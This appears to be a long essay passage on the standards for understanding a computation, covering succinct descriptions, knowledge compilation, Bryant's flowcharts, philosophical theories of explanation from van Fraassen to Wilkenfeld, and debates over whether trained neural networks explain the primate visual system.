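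Van der Werf and Winands list the game of Hex as *ultra-weakly* solved, which means that mathematicians know the result of perfect play from the starting position but may not know how to achieve it. John Nash proved that the first player can always win at Hex on a board of any size, but his proof contains no winning strategy. In contrast, someone who has read the search procedure for Go knows how to find the best move but will never find out what it is on a full-sized board.

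Two reasonable objections to the Go machine don't apply to systems that run quickly. One is that the machine is imaginary, because it would never finish its first move. Lillicrap and Kording, who wanted a compact way to judge Go positions, could fairly add that a procedure nobody can carry out has no practical use.

### Hash functions and multiplication

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits. Programmers use one called SHA-256 to check that nobody has altered a file. Its public specification describes every step. The function cuts the message into blocks, then mixes each block into the running result with 64 rounds of simple operations, such as adding numbers and shifting bits. A programmer can implement it in about a hundred lines of code, and a laptop can run it on a short message in about a millionth of a second.

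Suppose someone has a 256-bit SHA-256 fingerprint and wants a message that produces it. Unless they can guess what the message is likely to be, no known method is much better than trying one message after another, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The designers of SHA-256 know exactly how the function works, but this knowledge does not help them reverse it, which is why the function is useful. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, and if P equalled NP, fast methods for reversing functions of this kind would exist.

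Multiplication is a more familiar example. Children learn a short procedure for multiplying large numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find two large prime numbers from their product.

### Why a time limit is only a partial repair

A description of exhaustive search seems unsatisfactory because the search takes too long. We could therefore accept a description only if somebody can carry it out in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues similarly counted only programs that run within a time limit.

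Aaronson makes a similar suggestion about what it means to *know* a number. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, whose digits would fill about 30,000 pages. "The first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also describes exactly one prime, and it is easy to write a program that will eventually find it, but mathematicians would not say that they know this prime. Aaronson suggests that this is because a known algorithm produces the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, while nobody has a comparably efficient algorithm that provably produces the next prime.

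A time limit solves the problem with the Go machine, but the same few lines then pass on a three-by-three board and fail on a full-sized one. They began to pass on a five-by-five board in the early 2000s, when a computer first completed the search, even though nobody understood exhaustive search any better than before. Requiring polynomial time instead of setting a limit in seconds would remove the dependence on particular machines, but then we could no longer ask about a board of one fixed size.

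The more serious problem is that a time limit doesn't rule out the SHA-256 case, because SHA-256 is already fast. The limit applies to running the algorithm on one input, but the hard question, like the NP-complete one about the box of switches and the lamp, concerns all possible inputs. To fix this, we would have to require that a description also give quick answers to questions about all inputs. Somebody would have to choose those questions, so the description standard would then depend on a list of questions, as the question-answering standard does.

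### Ranking descriptions by length and by the questions they answer

Computer scientists have worked out part of this trade-off exactly for functions with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. In *knowledge compilation*, a program rewrites a formula once, slowly if necessary, into a form that allows quick answers to many later questions. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen such forms, called languages, by how briefly they can describe a function and by which of eight kinds of question they make easy to answer.

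Their definition of brevity compares whole languages. Language *L*₁ is *at least as succinct* as language *L*₂ if there is a polynomial *p* such that every sentence *α* in *L*₂ has an equivalent sentence *β* in *L*₁ with

|*β*| ≤ *p*(|*α*|)

Here |*α*| and |*β*| are the lengths of the sentences. The short sentence only has to exist, even if there is no quick way to find it. There may also be no quick way to fill in the answer sheet.

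The table lists five of the languages from most to least succinct, using the box of switches as the example. Checking a single setting is easy in all five.

| Language | How one writes the function | Questions that become easy |
|---|---|---|
| NNF | With AND and OR, and NOT only next to a switch | None of the eight |
| DNNF | The same, but parts joined by AND share no switches | Does any setting light the lamp? Which ones? |
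| d-DNNF | The same as DNNF, but parts joined by OR are never true together | Also: does every setting light the lamp? How many do? |
| OBDD | As a flowchart that checks the switches in the same order on every path | Also: do two boxes always agree? |
| MODS | As a list of all the settings that light the lamp | All eight |

The restrictions help for simple reasons. If two parts joined by AND share no switches, we can find a setting for each part separately and put them together. If they share a switch, one part might need it on and the other might need it off. Similarly, if two parts joined by OR are never true together, we can count the settings for each part and add the results. Otherwise we would count some settings twice. Each restriction rules out some short ways of writing a function, which is why the descriptions become longer. (That each language in the table is strictly less succinct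 than the one above it depends partly on an unproven assumption, somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that most computer scientists accept.)

Overlapping alternatives can make it hard to count the settings that satisfy a formula, even when finding one is easy. *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) gives the example of a formula that lists alternatives, such as "*a* and *b*, or *b* and *c*". Making any one alternative true satisfies the formula. Counting all the satisfying settings exactly is #P-complete, although a fast method gives a close estimate.

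Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical theorem about questions of the form "whenever the lamp is on, must at least one of these switches be in the position I name?" Under the same kind of assumption, some formulas have no short rewriting, in any language, that allows quick answers to all these questions.

All the answers to Ramaswamy's questions could fit in 46 kilobytes because he asks only 4*n* + 2 questions about each circuit. A question of the other kind can set each switch on, set it off or leave it out, which gives about 3ⁿ possible questions. A list of questions can rule out answer sheets only if it is long enough, but a list that long may also rule out every other short basis for quick answers.

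Darwiche and Marquis also distinguish languages that people can read and write fairly easily from those designed for quick answers. They remark that the most powerful languages of the second kind are not suitable for people to interpret directly. They were not proposing a theory of understanding, but their remark suggests that a person may learn nothing about an algorithm from reading a description of the function it computes, even if the description is short and allows quick answers.

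*On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still calls Darwiche and Marquis's map the standard reference, and other researchers have added to it. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) found, under a similar assumption, that some functions have no short d-DNNF but have a short description in another language that allows quick counting. In the experiments of *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026), substantially more problems could be rewritten as d-DNNFs than as OBDDs, and in much less time. People who don't need to know whether two boxes always agree therefore have good reason to choose d-DNNF, the looser language. This fits Darwiche and Marquis's advice to decide which questions matter and then choose the most succinct language that makes them easy to answer.

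### Ten pairs of switches

Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), developed the ordered flowcharts in the table and gave an example that shows both standards at work. Suppose a box has twenty switches in ten pairs, and the lamp lights when both switches in at least one pair are on. If we write AND as multiplication and OR as addition, the function is

*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ + … + *x*₁₉*x*₂₀

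Suppose the flowchart checks the switches pair by pair. If *x*₁ is off, it goes straight to the next pair. If *x*₁ is on, it checks *x*₂, and either ends with "lamp on" or goes to the next pair. This takes two nodes for each pair, plus one for each of the two possible results, for a total of 22.

If the flowchart checks the first switch in every pair before any of the second switches, it has to keep track of all ten results, because any of them might still matter. The first ten levels therefore form a complete tree with 1,023 nodes, and the whole flowchart has 2,048. Bryant compares this to a processor that reads the switches one at a time. The processor has to store ten bits in the bad order but hardly anything in the good order.

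Someone with either flowchart can count the settings that light the lamp, in a time proportional to the number of nodes. Someone who knows about the pairs doesn't need a flowchart. Each pair has four settings, and in three of them at least one switch is off. The lamp therefore stays dark in 3¹⁰ of the 4¹⁰ settings, and the number that light it is

4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 1,048,576 − 59,049 = 989,527

In this case, a short description gives the answer immediately. The large flowchart also contains the answer, but someone using it would have trouble noticing the pairs among its 2,048 nodes. That person could therefore answer questions about the system without being able to describe briefly what it computes and how.

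Bryant found that a person with some understanding of the problem can usually choose a suitable order without great difficulty, although finding the best order is a hard problem in general. A partial description can therefore help people get quick answers, but it doesn't always. Bryant proved that when a circuit multiplies two *n*-bit numbers, at least one digit of the result needs a flowchart with at least 2^(*n*/8) nodes, whatever the order. This proven minimum is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but in practice he found that some digits needed more than 100,000 nodes once the numbers had more than ten bits.

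Random questions can also be a poor test of understanding. If the box had a hundred pairs instead of ten, a random setting would leave the lamp dark with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion. A person who had never looked at the box and always answered "on" would pass any such test that we could realistically give.

The table below compares the cases. "Single inputs" means questions about what the system does with one given input.

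| What the person has | Question standard | Description standard |
|---|---|---|
| The rule about ten pairs of switches | Met | Met |
| A flowchart of the same box with 2,048 nodes | Met | Not met |
| The answer sheet for a neural circuit | Met for Ramaswamy's six questions | Not met |
| The search procedure for full-sized Go | Not met for the value of an opening position | Met |
| The specification of SHA-256 | Met for single inputs, not for finding a message from its fingerprint | Met |
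| The weights of a trained image network | Met for single inputs | Not met |

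## What do philosophers of science ask of explanation and understanding?

A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. Light travels in straight lines, so anyone who knows the height of the pole and the angle of the sun above the horizon can work out the length of the shadow:

shadow = height ÷ tan(angle)

When the sun is 53.1 degrees above the horizon, a 100-foot pole casts a 75-foot shadow. Calculating the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle also seems to explain why the shadow is that long. The same equation gives the pole's height from the shadow's length, but hardly anyone would say that the pole is 100 feet high *because* its shadow is 75 feet long.

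Philosophers often return to this example because it is a counterexample to the theory of explanation that started the modern debate. Carl Hempel held that people explain a fact by citing laws and circumstances that give good grounds for expecting it. The shadow gives good grounds for expecting the height, but as Bas van Fraassen notes in *The Scientific Image* (1980), it explains at most how somebody came to know the height. He also describes a case of explanation without such grounds. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis. But few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted that this patient would.

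The flagpole example also raises a difficulty for both the question standard and the description standard. Someone who knows the equation can quickly answer questions about the length of the pole or its shadow, and the equation briefly and accurately describes how the two lengths are related. Yet they might not know which length explains the other.

### Why this rather than that?

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. He sets out his theory in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a part of the same book, where a why-question consists of three things:

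- The **topic** is the fact that the person asks about, such as the shadow's being 75 feet long.
- The **contrast-class** is a set of alternatives that includes the topic.
- The **relevance relation** determines what sort of reason the person wants, such as an earlier event, a motive or a function.

In symbols, the question is ⟨*P*ₖ, *X*, *R*⟩, and an answer has the form "*P*ₖ, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". The answer is true if *P*ₖ and *A* are true and the other members of *X* are false. *A* must also be relevant in the sense *R* specifies.

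The answer depends on the contrast. Suppose someone asks why a pole's shadow is 75 feet long rather than 100. A good answer is that the sun has climbed past 45 degrees. If they have just measured the next pole's shadow at 60 feet and ask why this one is 75 feet rather than 60, a good answer is that this pole is 100 feet high and the other is only 80.

Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a story. A visitor to a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. His host says that he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old. A housemaid later tells the visitor that the host had killed a maid he loved, and had vowed that a shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset, so the tower had to be that high. If she is right, the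 shadow explains the height of the tower, at least for someone who wants to know the builder's motive.

Daniel Wilkenfeld points out in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that one can resist this conclusion by saying that the owner's *intention* to cast the shadow explains the tower, and that this intention came before the tower.

Even so, the story shows why van Fraassen's questions don't form the kind of list that the question standard requires. The same words can express different questions. A technician who asks why *Donkey Kong* won't start on a damaged 6502 may want to know which transistor is stuck, while a chip designer may want to know what that transistor was for. Some questions also don't arise for people who don't accept that the topic is true. One could fix a list of complete questions in advance, each with its topic, contrast and relevance relation, but it would suit only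 people with the same interests and background knowledge.

Wesley Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected that van Fraassen's account makes explanation too easy. If any relation can count as relevance, almost any fact can explain any other. If van Fraassen restricts the relation, he has to admit that good explanations have some objective merit besides fitting what people observe, which he denies.

Van Fraassen rejects bad answers by asking whether an answer is likely to be true, how strongly it favours the fact to be explained over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. In one example, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so "she is a woman" might seem to explain why it rejected Janet. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to the departments that reject most applicants. For someone who knows that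 Janet applied to history, her sex adds nothing to the explanation. Van Fraassen is even willing to count a witch's spell as relevant to why a piece of metal warped, because accepted science will rule it out when he evaluates the answer.

This rules out explanations that appeal to witches, but it doesn't rule out explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, the shadow's length implies that the pole is 100 feet high and excludes every other height. Van Fraassen rates such an answer as highly as possible on how well it favours the topic, the fact to be explained. Only the relevance relation can exclude the shadow, and that relation depends on what the person asking wants. Salmon and Kitcher seem to be right that van Fraassen's account is missing something.

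### What would happen if the pole were taller?

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward holds that people explain something when they can say how it would have differed if conditions had been different. For example, they explain the length of a pole's shadow when they can say that it would be 90 feet long if the pole were 120 feet high.

The change must be an **intervention**, which in this case means a change to the height of the pole that can affect the shadow only by way of that height. If workers saw 20 feet off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 60 feet. But if they wait for the sun to sink, the shadow grows and the pole stays as it was. The equation is the same in both directions, but only changes to the pole carry over to the other length, so the pole explains the shadow and the shadow doesn't explain the pole. (Philosophers who think that neuroscientists explain behaviour by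 describing mechanisms often build on this idea.)

Once someone has chosen the variables, they can form one of Woodward's questions by asking what would happen at any value of any variable, within the range where the relationship holds. A relationship involving a pole's height, for example, fails when the pole is so tall that it would buckle under its own weight. Jonas and Kording answered questions of this kind about the 6502 by lesioning it, and an experimenter could do the same for a worm by silencing every possible set of its neurons. The question standard covers only those possible questions that somebody puts on the list.

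Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's account hardly restricts the choice of variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer an explanation in terms of anger or interest rates to one in terms of particles, or favors explanations so abstract that they are almost empty. For example, we could explain the flagpole's shadow with a single variable that has two values, "arranged so as to cast a 75-foot shadow" and "not so arranged". Changing its value always changes whether the shadow is 75 feet long, but we learn nothing from it about poles or the sun.

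Woodward has since proposed rules for choosing variables, including that one should be able to set each variable independently of the others. Under this rule, people can't use the empty variable alongside the height of the pole, but they can still use it instead of the height. Engineers and scientists usually know which variables are worth using, but when they study a trained network or a brain, they are often still trying to find that out.

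### Can someone understand an explanation they have memorised?

A student may memorize that the shadow is 75 feet long because the pole is 100 feet high and the sun is 53.1 degrees above the horizon. The student can then answer van Fraassen's question correctly, but may have no idea what the answer means.

This student doesn't meet the standard for understanding that Alison Hills sets in *Understanding Why* (2016). People who understand why something is so can follow an explanation of it, put it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this in similar cases, and can give the right reasons when given only the conclusion. The student would have to predict the shadow of an 80-foot pole and explain why a third pole has a longer shadow than either. Hills doesn't list the new cases in advance, so nobody can prepare an answer sheet for them like the one for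 Ramaswamy's six questions.

But people can memorise more than single answers. Wilkenfeld remembers a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. Suppose he had also memorised what to write whenever he made a mistake. He could then repair the proof as an expert can, but he would need instructions longer than the proof itself. Wilkenfeld uses this case against his own earlier theory, which tied understanding to what people can do with their representations.

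Hills could reply that the student would still fail on a new proof. Any realistic student would, if the new proof were different enough. But a student with a large enough store of instructions might pass a test that asked only for close variations.

Kareem Khalifa disagrees with Hills that understanding requires a special ability. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), he argues that understanding why something happened means knowing an explanation of it, and that people understand it better as they learn more of the correct explanations and how these fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt this view. One can know that it is raining while knowing very little about rain, whereas understanding seems harder to acquire and more connected.

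Wilkenfeld's example of his six-year-old daughter is a useful test of Khalifa's account. She knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long, but she can do very little with this knowledge. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can say why they overrun and how he probably felt. Khalifa can say that both understand why he was late, and that his spouse understands it better because she knows more of the explanation. Wilkenfeld also accepts that the child has some understanding, so the example doesn't refute Khalifa.

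Hills describes a harder case for Khalifa. A student learns from a reliable book why Napoleon was a great general. Her history teacher, who is usually right, then tells her he wasn't. She ignores the teacher. Hills thinks the student no longer *knows* why Napoleon was great, because she has been given a good reason to doubt it, but still understands it as well as before. According to Wilkenfeld, Khalifa grants her only a minimal and somewhat misguided understanding.

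The Napoleon case depends on what it takes to know something, and people's intuitions about that differ. Hills and Khalifa would probably agree in practice about the flagpole, since a person who knows how heights, angles and shadows are related can almost certainly handle a new pole. Khalifa's view fits less well with the description standard. On his view, people improve their understanding by adding explanations, and keeping the result short doesn't count as an improvement.

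### Fewer facts to accept

Other philosophers have tied understanding to explaining more from fewer assumptions. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* traces the discussion to a challenge from Michael Friedman, who in 1974 asked how an explanation gives anyone understanding. He answered that it reduces the number of independent facts people have to accept without explanation. Before Newton, for instance, people had to accept facts about the moon, the tides and the paths of projectiles separately, but Newton derived all of them from a few principles.

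Kitcher later counted patterns of argument instead of facts. Newman summarises the idea as recognising an event as an instance of a pattern that covers many similar events. The best set of patterns is, roughly, the smallest one that yields the most conclusions.

Kitcher used this to deal with the flagpole. We already explain the sizes of things by how they came about, such as a tree growing or somebody cutting a pole to a certain length. We could add a second pattern that derives heights from shadows, but it would give almost no new conclusions, because anything with a shadow also has a history. Since the extra pattern makes the set larger for little gain, Kitcher leaves it out, so on his account the shadow doesn't explain the height. This is an ingenious way to get the right result from brevity alone, but most people would say the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height because it didn't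 cause it, regardless of the number of patterns.

Van Fraassen doubts that brevity matters in the way Friedman and Kitcher suppose. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of his book, he calls it absurd to think that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. In his view, the good reasons to prefer simple, unified theories are reasons to *use* them, not to believe them. His objection doesn't count against the description standard, which concerns what people understand and separately requires accuracy.

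Paul Humphreys raised a more damaging objection with an example from logic. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "not", "and" and "or". They could use a single one, the Sheffer stroke, where *p* | *q* means "not both *p* and *q*". The others then become:

- not *p*: *p* | *p*
- *p* and *q*: (*p* | *q*) | (*p* | *q*)
- *p* or *q*: (*p* | *p*) | (*q* | *q*)

One connective and a single axiom are enough for the logic of such sentences. This is more unified than an ordinary textbook system, but nearly everyone finds it harder to understand. (The proof that Wilkenfeld's fellow student memorised was for a system of this kind.)

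Friedman and Kitcher could reply that the stroke only seems economical. It shortens the list of connectives but lengthens every formula that contains them, and the two-part code described earlier would count both. This reply isn't enough if a system saves more on its axioms than it loses on its formulas. Wilkenfeld replies that most people can't easily unpack the Sheffer system, so for them it is something to memorise, not a compressed form of anything. He suggests that its unfamiliar symbol isn't the whole problem. Gottlob Frege's system uses only the familiar "not" and "if", and logicians still seem to have gained something by replacing it with rules closer to how people reason.

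### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld therefore wants a short representation that people can also expand. Person A understands an object better than person B, in a given context, to the extent that A has a representation, and a process for unpacking it, that meet these conditions:

1. Together they can generate more information about the object, of a kind that is useful in that context.
2. This includes at least some information about which information is relevant there.
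3. The representation is accurate.
4. It has a shorter description length.

An "object" can be almost anything, including an event, a proof or a person. Wilkenfeld measures description length with a version of the two-part code and leaves open exactly how people's minds compress.

Suppose one person has a table of the 100-foot pole's shadow lengths for each whole degree of the sun's elevation from 1 to 89, and another has the equation and the pole's height. The person with the equation needs to remember far less and can also calculate shadows for half degrees and other poles. By Wilkenfeld's definition, that person understands the shadow better.

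Both halves of the definition matter. The search procedure for Go is short, but nobody can carry it out on a full-sized board, so it gives little understanding of a position there. An answer sheet is easy to use, but it is about as long as the answers. Wilkenfeld shares the description standard's requirement of a short, accurate representation and the question standard's requirement that people can get useful information from it. Like van Fraassen, he lets the context determine which information is useful.

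He argues that understanding must involve brevity. The smallest state of mind that is enough for understanding a complicated thing must fit into a person's head, since otherwise it couldn't be what we mean when we say that the person understands. It must therefore be simpler than the thing. People who understand the theory of heat, for example, need the general principles by which moving molecules produce heat, and some way to recover the details, but they needn't remember every theorem. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that the representation must be small enough for a human mind, not that the shorter of two manageable representations is always better.

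Wilkenfeld admits that some compression doesn't help understanding at all. If a proof contained a run of similar symbols, a student could memorise a quick rule for that run and learn the rest by heart, which would save space without explaining anything. He replies that he is describing what people understand, and that the sorts of compression people find useful generally do help them. It would be surprising if a person could store a proof as patterns of symbols, though a computer might.

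The reply makes the definition depend on facts about human memory. It also leaves a difficulty. If 22 measurements roughly follow a simple curve, with some random error, a much more complicated curve might fit all of them more closely. Wilkenfeld concedes that if we want to understand only those 22 points, the complicated curve can give more understanding than the simple one plus a list of errors. The simple curve is better for understanding how the measurements fit into the wider world, because it predicts new ones better.

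As for the flagpole, Wilkenfeld's definition doesn't mention causes, and he thinks it shouldn't. People understand proofs, though there are no causes in mathematics. They also sometimes understand an event mainly by its effects. Someone who knows that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War can work out that he was important and that his killers were probably foreigners. If a person who asks *why* the pole is 100 feet high wants its cause, only a cause will answer the question, but Wilkenfeld considers that a fact about the question. His view is close to van Fraassen's and raises the same worry, since he gives no general reason to prefer the causal question.

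### Recognising consequences without exact calculation

Henk de Regt also requires both simplicity and answers. He calls a theory *intelligible* to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations, which is very close to Feynman's test. In his view, they understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them.

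Anyone who understands how shadows work can say, without a calculator, that a shadow will lengthen towards evening, that it is shortest when the sun is highest, and that a pole twice as tall casts a shadow twice as long. They can tell which consequences are characteristic without being given a list of questions. The theory must be simple enough for such reasoning, but de Regt doesn't judge this by its length, because experts with the right skills may find a long theory intelligible, while a short one may be opaque even to them.

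This seems to count against scientists who depend on computers. Wilkenfeld answers the same objection to his own view by saying that such scientists usually understand a good deal without the machine. They know what kind of result to expect and how to get a precise one, and they remember earlier results. We would still say that an astronomer understood supernovae even if her computer had just frozen. But people who knew only which button started the program would not understand much, however good its predictions, and neither would a person who had only a perfect simulator.

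A harder problem for de Regt is that scientists can reason easily with a false theory. He accepts this, and he and Victor Gijsbers have argued that the chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, did understand combustion. Van Fraassen says that Newton explained the tides, even though his theory is incorrect. The problem is more serious for a trained network, where an account like the Clock may be intelligible and still describe the wrong algorithm.

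### Compression of the wrong kind

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) also links understanding to compression, and offers a definition meant to cover machines and organisations as well as people. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

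Memorising is the limiting case with no compression. In terms of the two-part code, the hypothesis *H* has to make the data *D* shorter than a plain list:

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

Freeborn considers this necessary but not sufficient. A network can compress its training pictures by relying on a background or texture that happens to go with the right label, which he calls "compression of the wrong kind".

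Suppose someone wants to estimate the heights of flagpoles from photographs, and the sun is at 53.1 degrees in all the sample photographs. The short rule "multiply the shadow by four-thirds" gives the correct height for every pole in the sample. But when the sun is at 45 degrees, a 100-foot pole has a 100-foot shadow, and the rule gives 133 feet.

Freeborn addresses this by testing whether a system's predictions stay roughly the same under changes that make no difference to the property. The four-thirds rule fails this test because its predictions change with the hour of the day, which makes no difference to the height of a pole. The test is a stronger safeguard than Wilkenfeld's appeal to what people find useful, because people might find the rule very useful until the sun moved. But somebody has to decide which changes make no difference, and Freeborn acknowledges that the choice depends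 on the interests of whoever makes it.

Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, revises the view that understanding involves compression. He models the content of someone's understanding as a graph, a network of connected points, that can be made smaller. Because the model also includes the idea that people who understand a subject grasp how its parts fit together, a short rule that leaves out the connections would presumably not be enough.

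A surveyor who measures the sun's angle and uses the full equation will correctly calculate a pole's height from its shadow at any hour. By Freeborn's definition, the surveyor understands the pole's height, although the shadow doesn't explain it. Freeborn deliberately leaves causes out of his basic definition, and suggests that a stronger, causal kind of understanding would also require correct predictions about interventions.

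## Does a model that predicts the brain explain it?

In the mid-2010s, trained neural networks began to predict the activity of cells in the visual system better than any earlier model. Neuroscientists have argued since then about whether predicting this activity amounts to explaining it. A surveyor can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow without learning why the pole is that high. Similarly, the networks predict this activity well, but nobody can briefly describe how any of them does it.

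### From edge detectors to trained networks

When a monkey recognises an object, signals from its eyes pass through a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual pathway. The chain starts in the cortex with V1, continues through areas such as V4 and ends in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. Later researchers condensed this into a formula for a small patch of stripes, called a Gabor filter:

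*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2) × cos(2π*f*(*x* cos θ + *y* sin θ))

Here *x* and *y* give the position in the patch, *f* sets how fine the stripes are, and θ sets their tilt. The first factor makes the stripes fade with distance from the centre. The model cell responds more strongly the more the image resembles the stripes.

In their paired papers *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) note that the formula is too simple to be quite right. But people can reason with it in their heads and see, for instance, that a model without the filters for vertical stripes would be bad at finding vertical edges. The formula therefore does well by both the question and description standards.

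Nobody found a comparable formula for V4 or IT. Daniel Yamins and colleagues took a different approach in 2014, and it became the usual one:

1. Build a network with about as many layers as the pathway has areas.
2. Train it to recognise objects, typically by sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It learns nothing from brain recordings.
3. Show images to the network and to monkeys. For each recorded cell, find the weighted sum of the units in one layer that best matches the cell's responses to some of the images.
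4. Test whether the same weighted sum predicts the cell's responses to the other images.

Late layers predicted IT and middle layers predicted V4, both better than any earlier model. Untrained networks, shallower networks and the wrong layers all did worse. So did an "ideal observer" that was always given the object's category but could not work it out from an image. Such networks also predict V1 better than the Gabor formula does, but the formula is a shorter description. Researchers do not yet have a model of V1 that is as short as the formula and as accurate as the networks.

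The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how these models changed the field. A paper may now compare a dozen of them. Brain-Score, a website researchers set up in 2018, has ranked more than 200 models of vision. All of these models match people at some task, so the rankings depend on finer points, such as whether a model makes the same mistakes as people.

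Modellers often report such results as "variance explained", which can suggest that the question of explanation is settled. The usual measure is

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

If *R*² is 0.6, the model's squared errors total 40 per cent of those from always guessing the cell's average response. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that the model "explains" the response only in a statistical sense. A model could reach an *R*² of 1 without showing why the cell responds as it does.

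### Do the parts have to match?

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto the mechanism that produces it. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. Otherwise the model only describes the phenomenon. Philosophers call this requirement model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M.

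One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people coordinate their fingers. Anyone who moves both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up will find that the fingers slip into moving as mirror images. Let φ be the lag between the fingers, with φ = 0 for mirror images and φ = π for parallel movement. The model is

dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

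When φ is close to π, small deviations die away if *b*/*a* is more than ¼ and grow if it is less. The ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so parallel movement breaks down at a certain speed. Mirror movement stays stable at every speed, which is why people don't switch from mirror to parallel movement. One equation is therefore enough to answer many questions about the behaviour. But φ, *a* and *b* don't stand for any cells or connections, so by Kaplan and Craver's requirement the model doesn't explain the switch.

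For them, a model succeeds if it correctly matches the mechanism. This supports the description standard's requirement of accuracy but not of brevity, since a model as long as the brain's wiring diagram could succeed. Such a match also helps meet part of the question standard, because someone who knows which variable stands for which cells can say what should happen after an intervention on those cells.

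Networks do badly under a strict reading of the requirement. Their units pass on numbers, whereas nerve cells send electrical pulses, or spikes, and the usual training method seems biologically implausible. There is also evidence against a match between a network's layers and successive brain areas. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, cites a test by Sexton and Love, who translated recorded brain activity into the activity of a network's layers and checked how well the network then categorised images. Activity from early visual areas worked only when they put it into a late layer. If layers and areas corresponded in order, it should have worked in an early one.

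Other philosophers, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), have tried to make the idea of a match more exact. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses the theory of causal abstraction to say when a system carries out a given computation. Suppose we think that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third, and that certain units hold the first sum. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity of those units with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. An account that passes many such tests can be short and still match the mechanism. Researchers can easily run these tests on a network, but they can rarely copy a pattern of activity into a living brain.

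### Another monkey as the yardstick

Cao and Yamins accept the spirit of 3M but think that applying it strictly would hold networks to a higher standard than neuroscientists use for brains. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so researchers can't match one brain to another cell by cell. They have to use a transformation, such as a weighted sum, to predict the activity of cells in one animal from cells in the other. Cao and Yamins propose mapping a network onto a brain with the same kind of transformation that works between two brains.

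They also require the model to be *runnable*, meaning it must perform the task on new inputs of the kind the animal gets. They look for the least detailed description that still does this. A diagram with one box for each brain area leaves out too much, because nobody could use it to recognise a cat in a photograph. A network of simple units leaves out spikes and ion channels, but if it still performs the task and predicts the animal's behaviour, those details probably didn't matter for that ability. On this view, a model succeeds if it does the task and corresponds to the brain about as well as another animal's brain does, however long its description is.

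If this were the only test, the best model of a monkey's visual system would be another monkey. Thompson quotes an old remark that the best material model for a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A second monkey can do the task and maps onto the first as well as anything could, but a scientist who acquired one would understand no more than before.

Cao and Yamins can agree, since they also want people to be able to reason with a model, either directly or through tools that let them query it efficiently. Using such tools is close to the standard of answering questions about a system, though without a fixed list of questions. They see no good reason to expect a short formula for a trained network or a brain, because long optimisation tends to produce complicated systems.

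### Why the network came out as it did

In the second of their papers, Cao and Yamins try to explain a system's features by the task it performs. They imagine a landscape in which each point is one setting of a network's weights, and the height of the point is how well the network performs with those weights. If there is only one peak, any system that does the task well must have much the same features, and the task explains why it has them. If there are many scattered peaks, the features depend mostly on accidents of the system's history.

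They think vision is closer to the first case, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if a network trained only on labelled photographs predicted the responses of cells in V4 and IT without sharing anything important with them. This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study the training recipe, but here the recipe is also supposed to explain features of a brain that nobody trained that way.

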